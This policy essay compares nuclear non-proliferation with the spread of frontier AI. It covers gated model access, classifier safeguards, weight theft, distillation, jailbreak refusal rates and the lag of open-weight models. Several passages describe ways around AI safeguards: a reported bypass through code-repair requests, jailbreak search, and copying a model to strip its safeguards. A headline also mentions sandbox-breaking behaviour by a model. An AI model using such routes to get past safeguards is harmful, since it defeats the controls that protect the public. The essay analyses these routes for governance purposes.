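After Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, the United States launched Atoms for Peace, under which it published reactor research, trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. An American official warned in a 1955 document, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, that many countries could soon make fissile material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes".

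India used civilian nuclear aid to develop a nuclear explosive. Canada supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water to slow its neutrons. India promised both countries that it would use them for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for inspections. It then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. On 18 May 1974, it used some of that plutonium in an underground nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert.

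India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. The claim had some basis, since both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining, but the same explosives could also be used as weapons. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

The case shows that a promise is worth little without inspection. It is weaker evidence against sharing reactors under inspection, since most countries that received American research reactors never built a bomb.

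#### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Enrichment is harder to share safely than reactors are. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using a standard formula. If a plant turns F kilograms of uranium into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is:

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The small letters p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the original uranium. The table applies the formula to 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity, in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It assumes that the waste at every stage contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

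| Enrichment reached | Uranium remaining | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 530 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 28 kg | 100% |

The early stages of enrichment take the most work because the plant has to process tonnes of material to remove the unwanted uranium-238. By the time it has made reactor fuel, the plant has discarded more than nine-tenths of the original uranium as waste. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. If its owner rearranged the centrifuges, a plant that can enrich that much uranium to 5 per cent could make enough weapons-grade uranium for more than 25 bombs a year.

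The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear energy is therefore much riskier if it covers enrichment as well as electricity. A country can generate nuclear power without an enrichment plant if another country supplies the fuel. Russia does this for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and has agreed to take the fuel back after use. Engineers can also make the technology itself less dangerous. Many early research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, and since 1978 the United States has helped their owners switch to fuel that is much less useful for bombs.

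### Serving a model while keeping its weights

A company that offers its model through an API keeps the weights and can screen how people use the model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse before the model answers. If they find any, the company can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. The company can also check who its customers are, keep records and close accounts. It can loosen restrictions for some customers without training a different model for them.

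In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first companies to join included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reports in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that it was admitting about 150 more organisations.

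A week later, Anthropic released one new model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that only the safeguards differ. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. OpenAI made a similar division in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

| Model | Who could use it at launch | What the company withheld from them |
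|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations | Use outside defensive security work |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The general public | Hacking and most biology and chemistry |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Project Glasswing partners | Most biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6 Astra, general version (September) | Selected organisations, then paying ChatGPT users and developers | Advanced hacking tasks |
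| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber version (September) | A small group of testers | None of its cyber capabilities |

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra's testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI regards defensive security as an important source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to admit more customers.

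#### How well the safeguards separate the uses

For most work, ordinary users lose very little. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page on the version released in November, reports that the public model scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific computing tasks and the restricted one 75.3 per cent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than with the previous version and claimed that the safeguards were just as robust.

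In cybersecurity, the benefits are harder to separate from the danger because attackers and defenders both look for flaws. The general version of Astra will review and repair code but refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Defenders sometimes need that proof to persuade a software maker to act, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, so the decision whether to help depended more on who was asking.

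Anthropic also shares some of the benefit without sharing the model. Business customers outside its vetting programme can have Mythos 5.2 scan their software through a separate product, Claude Security. They get a list of flaws but cannot give the model whatever instructions they like. A criminal might still submit somebody else's code, but offering only scans is much safer than letting everyone use Mythos freely.

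Biology remains the hardest case. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rely on blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons, so Fable 5 sends most biology questions to the older model. This restriction keeps the dangerous capability from the public, but it also withholds much of the benefit, including help that Anthropic says made parts of its own drug design about ten times faster.

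### Three weeks without Fable

The companies chose the first users, but the US government showed that it could overrule them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality at once.

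Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It replied that the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, but if its account is right, the alleged misuse looked exactly like ordinary code maintenance.

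In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and at the end of the month it lifted the restrictions on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### How access leaks into possession

Anyone who steals a model's weights becomes a holder and can run the model without the company's classifiers and record-keeping. Companies do not publish the size of their best models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. A thief could copy that in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would stretch the copying to nearly 12 days and give the company more time to notice, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the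 weights out on a disk.

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. At Fable 5.2's price of 40 dollars per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), a billion tokens of answers would cost about 40,000 dollars, plus a smaller charge for the questions. That is far less than the roughly 100 million dollars that Emery-Xu and colleagues gave as the cost of computing for many frontier applications. The imitator still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

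Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way for competing models in "authoritarian countries". It fears the copies would spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards. Fable's classifiers also check for distillation and send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. A single request for programming help looks harmless, so the company has to find patterns across many requests and accounts. Restricted access helps a little, because nobody can train on answers the model never gives. But a copy that learned to program well from Fable would also learn much of what a hacker needs.

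Users can also misuse a model without having a copy of it if they find a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one that worked on almost any request and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects someone to succeed eventually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone making ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past those refusals at least once. OpenAI also has other defences, including classifiers, and can close an account after a few attempts.

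A company can fix a jailbreak for every user at once, but it cannot take back stolen weights or an imitation of its model that someone has already built. According to a headline on VKTR, a website about AI in business, an unauthorised group used Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. If so, Anthropic could still have cut off the group's access.

### Depending on a service that can stop

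States that rely on foreign suppliers have long complained about the suppliers' power to stop deliveries. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to two reactors it was building at Tarapur, near Bombay. In 1978, after India's nuclear test, Congress banned such exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India said this broke the contract, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States saw the power to stop deliveries as its main safeguard.

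Iran makes a similar complaint about Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France in which the shah's government bought a stake in the 1970s. Iran never received any uranium from it, and Iranian officials have often given this as a reason for enriching uranium at home. They leave out that the revolutionary government itself cancelled much of the nuclear programme. The IAEA's fuel bank only partly addresses the fear of being denied fuel, because its stock is small.

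China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The June 2026 order gave other countries a more practical reason to worry, because it covered allies as well as rivals. A British hospital that had moved its work to Fable would have lost the model overnight, with no explanation and no way to appeal.

Screening access for misuse also exposes the secrets of every user, much as inspections expose those of the technology's holder. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models to look for misuse, so a foreign ministry that used them would give an American company a record of its questions. Anthropic plans to let businesses keep the records on their own computers and run its automatic checks there, which would help if the customer trusted the checks.

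### What each regime needs

A small club needs benefits that it can share with the countries it excludes without also sharing the danger. The releases of 2026 suggest that its members could share a great deal, perhaps most of what outsiders want from AI apart from advanced biology and security work. To make the offer credible, they would have to limit their own power to withdraw access, for example by promising notice and an independent appeal. But a club that could never cut off a dangerous user would lose much of its control.

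International custody depends even more on being able to separate the benefits from the danger, because its members give up holding the technology themselves. The 1946 plan relied on a physical distinction between safe and dangerous work. An AI authority could instead distinguish between users, giving them access to the same model with different safeguards. It would then have to decide which laboratories in rival countries could use the biology tools, and members would fight over those decisions as well as over the profits.

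A country with a monopoly on a dangerous technology can use it at home without separating the benefits from the dangers, because it keeps both. It needs to separate them only if it wants to share the benefits abroad. A cap or ban would sacrifice far fewer benefits if the two could be separated, since governments could forbid the dangerous work and leave the rest alone. Otherwise, a ban on AI that can design viruses would also deprive people of the gene therapies that the same AI could help develop.

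Wide possession does not require separating the benefits from the danger, because everyone gets the whole technology and accepts both. Good access weakens the case for wide possession, since a hospital that can rent a model cheaply gains little from owning the weights. Owning them would still protect the hospital against losing the service, which has been a stronger argument since June 2026.

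## How fast the technology spreads

Hospitals and criminals who lose access to a frontier model can usually download one about as good within a year. Restricting a technology therefore delays its spread, and the value of doing so depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time. For nuclear weapons, the delay lasted years, and sometimes decades.

### Ten states in 61 years

| State | First bomb | Years after the previous state |
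|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3 |
| France | February 1960 | 7 |
| China | October 1964 | 5 |
| Israel | About 1967, with no confirmed test | 3 |
| India | May 1974 | 7 |
| South Africa | About 1979, never tested and later dismantled | 5 |
| Pakistan | About 1987, tested in May 1998 | 8 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 19 |

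The first five states took 19 years and the next five took 42, although the later ones started with better-known physics and cheaper equipment.

Making the enriched uranium and plutonium was the most expensive part of building the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project had cost about 2 billion dollars by the end of 1945, and more than four-fifths of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced these materials. A country that started later could avoid the Americans' mistakes but still needed plants of this kind.

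Building a nuclear weapon also took skills that nobody could write down. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviets copied it but still needed four years after Hiroshima to build one, longer than the Americans had needed after their army took charge of the project in 1942. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful programmes begun before 1970 had taken about seven years on average, while later ones had taken about 17. He blamed the slowdown on rulers who interfered with their scientists' work.

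Politics slowed the spread further, because most countries that could have built a bomb decided against it or gave way to pressure.

Copying model weights avoids many of these obstacles. Fuchs could pass on only instructions, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) concludes that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. This is much truer of copying a model than of training a new one.

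### AI lags in months

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

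The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the rule required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Under that stricter rule, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, would not have matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

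The average gap in scores was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag can still mean a substantial difference.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and the index cannot include a model without enough public results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often rent the models from outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

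The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

#### Hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at a more dangerous skill, hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

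AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk. Open models can also be cheaper to use. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about 85 dollars with the closed models and an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2.

These tests leave out some of the difficulty of real attacks, because nobody was defending the simulated networks and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. But AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

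The next results suggest that open-weight models did not catch up quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry then found that the newer GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before. His index uses different tests from AISI's, so the two figures do not prove that the gap grew.

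#### What the lags do not measure

All these estimates measure how long it takes before anyone can download a comparable model, whereas the dates of nuclear tests show how long it took for one more state to build a bomb. The closer AI equivalent is the time a second company takes to match the first, which can be very short. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, while the Soviet Union took four years to match the United States' first nuclear test.

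The open-weight lag also depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish their models' weights. Alibaba already offers some of its Qwen models only through an API. If the others did the same, the public would fall further behind, although just as many companies would be able to build such models.

### Cheaper training

Capabilities would still spread if nobody published weights, though more slowly, because the cost of training is falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide this process into two effects. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys better performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets keep moving ahead.

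Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000 on a training run, and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of four each year. The first can afford a billion-dollar capability today. The second has to wait 3.3 years and the third 8.3. But by the time the second can afford it, the first can spend its $1 billion on training that would cost $100 billion today. New dangers will therefore usually appear first in the models of a few rich companies, where a government can look for them, and reach everyone else later.

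Pilz and colleagues write that followers catch up if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did with software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. They add that a small advantage can still be worth a great deal if people use the technology to compete against each other, as in lawsuits or financial trading. Leaders have also spent more on each generation of models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about 4.6 million dollars to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million.

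#### How quickly the cost falls

Training gets cheaper because chips improve and developers find more efficient methods (algorithmic progress). Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to classify images with a given accuracy halved every nine months, so efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four-fold a year.

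Together, the range for language models and the improvement in chips imply that the cost falls by a factor of between 2.6 and 7.5 a year. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, a capability becomes 1,000 times cheaper in ln(1,000)/ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in cost | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
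| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

After a 1,000-fold fall in cost, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost 100,000 dollars, which a small firm or a well-funded terrorist group could afford. If costs fell 3-fold a year instead of 6-fold, there would be almost two and a half more years of warning.

Small developers may have to wait longer than the table implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 and found in 2025 that most of the gain came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A single rate of progress therefore overstates how quickly models trained with little compute improve.

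But recent followers have caught up much faster than gains in training efficiency can explain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much computing power, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls 2.8-fold a year, an eleven-fold reduction should take 2.3 years. Even at 5.3-fold a year, it should take about a year and a half.

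Followers also know from the leader's success that a capability is possible, hire people who know the methods, and can train their models on answers from the leader's models. Leading companies can therefore slow the spread somewhat by guarding their methods and outputs, but they cannot stop chips and algorithms from improving.

### Using the time

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in an April 2025 essay that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. As a capability gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep it from all dangerous people has to watch more and more of the population, until the controls become intrusive and ineffective. She thinks governments should instead prepare society for the capability in the period between its first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

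Pilz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. They wanted governments to require large developers to assess what would happen if a dangerous capability spread, and to share that information. Leaders could also use their better models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Even if followers reached the same level of performance, a leader with more chips could run more copies of its model.

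The history of encryption somewhat supports Toner's view. Until the 1970s, governments kept most advanced cryptography to themselves. Academics then invented and published methods that anyone could use, computers that could run them became cheap, and in 2000 the United States gave up most of its controls on exporting them. The spread did more good than harm because encryption mainly protects people, but it is much less certain that a model that can design viruses would mainly protect them.

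The main objection to her argument is that some capabilities may have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. They therefore want governments to prepare restrictions on capabilities that heavily favour attackers, rather than rely on adaptation alone.

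The period may also be too short. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, so a lag of four to seven months would not be enough to develop a vaccine. Governments could start earlier on defences that work against many diseases, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, but few have done much. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of biological research that could be used for harm.

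Some dangerous models may arrive with no warning period. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. One modern AI chip could do that in about three days. A university department could build a similar tool that helped people design pathogens, and controls on large training runs would not delay it.

Toner's approach is therefore strongest for hacking, where defenders can repair software in months if they have the staff and the will. For biology, a delay helps only if governments know how they will use it, and the most dangerous tools may need restrictions for much longer.

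### A lead that grows

All this assumes that others catch up, but Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why they might not. A frontier model costs a great deal to train but only a few cents per use, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost over the most people. It can also pay for specialised data that its rivals cannot afford, and build its models into software that people already use. If AI systems also began to make discoveries that built on each other, the leader's advantage would grow with each one.

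A monopoly could then form without anyone agreeing to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is not unlikely, and note that it would make some kinds of control easier. Inspectors would have more time to find a challenger that needed years to catch up. But everyone else would have to hope that the leader behaved well.

Theft could also shorten a lead, since the methods may be easy to steal even if the chips are not. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

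By late 2026 there was some evidence that the leaders were widening their lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Washington had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rented computing power to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly delayed its releases as a result. American companies had also made their models harder to imitate. Mozilla had estimated in September that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and Tom's Hardware says the gap might grow to nine. On one widely used index, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change to the index's tests had slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

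By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind.

Raschka's method measures a model's lag by counting back to the date when the leading models had the same score. A model can be 93 days behind and still score far below the leader. When a leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in scores widens at once, but the lag grows by only one day at a time, so a growing lead takes time to appear in the lag. Defenders care most about the lag because it is how long they have to prepare, while rivals in a conflict care more about the difference in ability.

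Neither measure shows a single company getting further ahead of all the others. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta between Anthropic and the best Chinese developer. AI systems already do much of the programming at AI companies. Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of AI improving itself, but several companies have such systems. If the lead is growing, it belongs to a group of American companies, which looks more like the beginning of a club than a monopoly.

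### Why release is permanent

A country can give up nuclear weapons in a way that others can check. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, and inspectors could check the amounts.

Nobody can confirm that every copy of a model's published weights has been deleted. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them but could not get them back. According to AISI, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

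The danger from a published model can still shrink. Most of its hacking skills will become less useful once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. Help with designing a biological virus would remain dangerous for much longer, because a better model does not by itself make people immune to the disease.

The order in which governments try different regimes matters because they cannot reverse wide possession of a model that people have already downloaded. A monopoly, a small club or an international body can publish a model later if it turns out to be safe enough. After publication, governments could still restrict the model's successors, but neither international custody of data centres nor a cap on training would remove the copies on private computers.

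When governments are unsure how dangerous a model is, they have good reason to start with few holders and add more later. But the restriction can become permanent, since a holder can always say that it needs more tests. Starting with few holders is safer if they agree in advance on a date or a test for widening access. It also works only if all of them cooperate, since a single developer can end the restriction by publishing a comparable model.

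Governments also have much less time to choose than they had in 1946, three years before the first Soviet bomb. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by as little as they do in 2026, a capability that frightened governments into starting talks could be available to download less than a year after the talks began. Governments would have to agree on restrictions before the capability appeared, or persuade every company that had it to keep the weights private while they negotiated.
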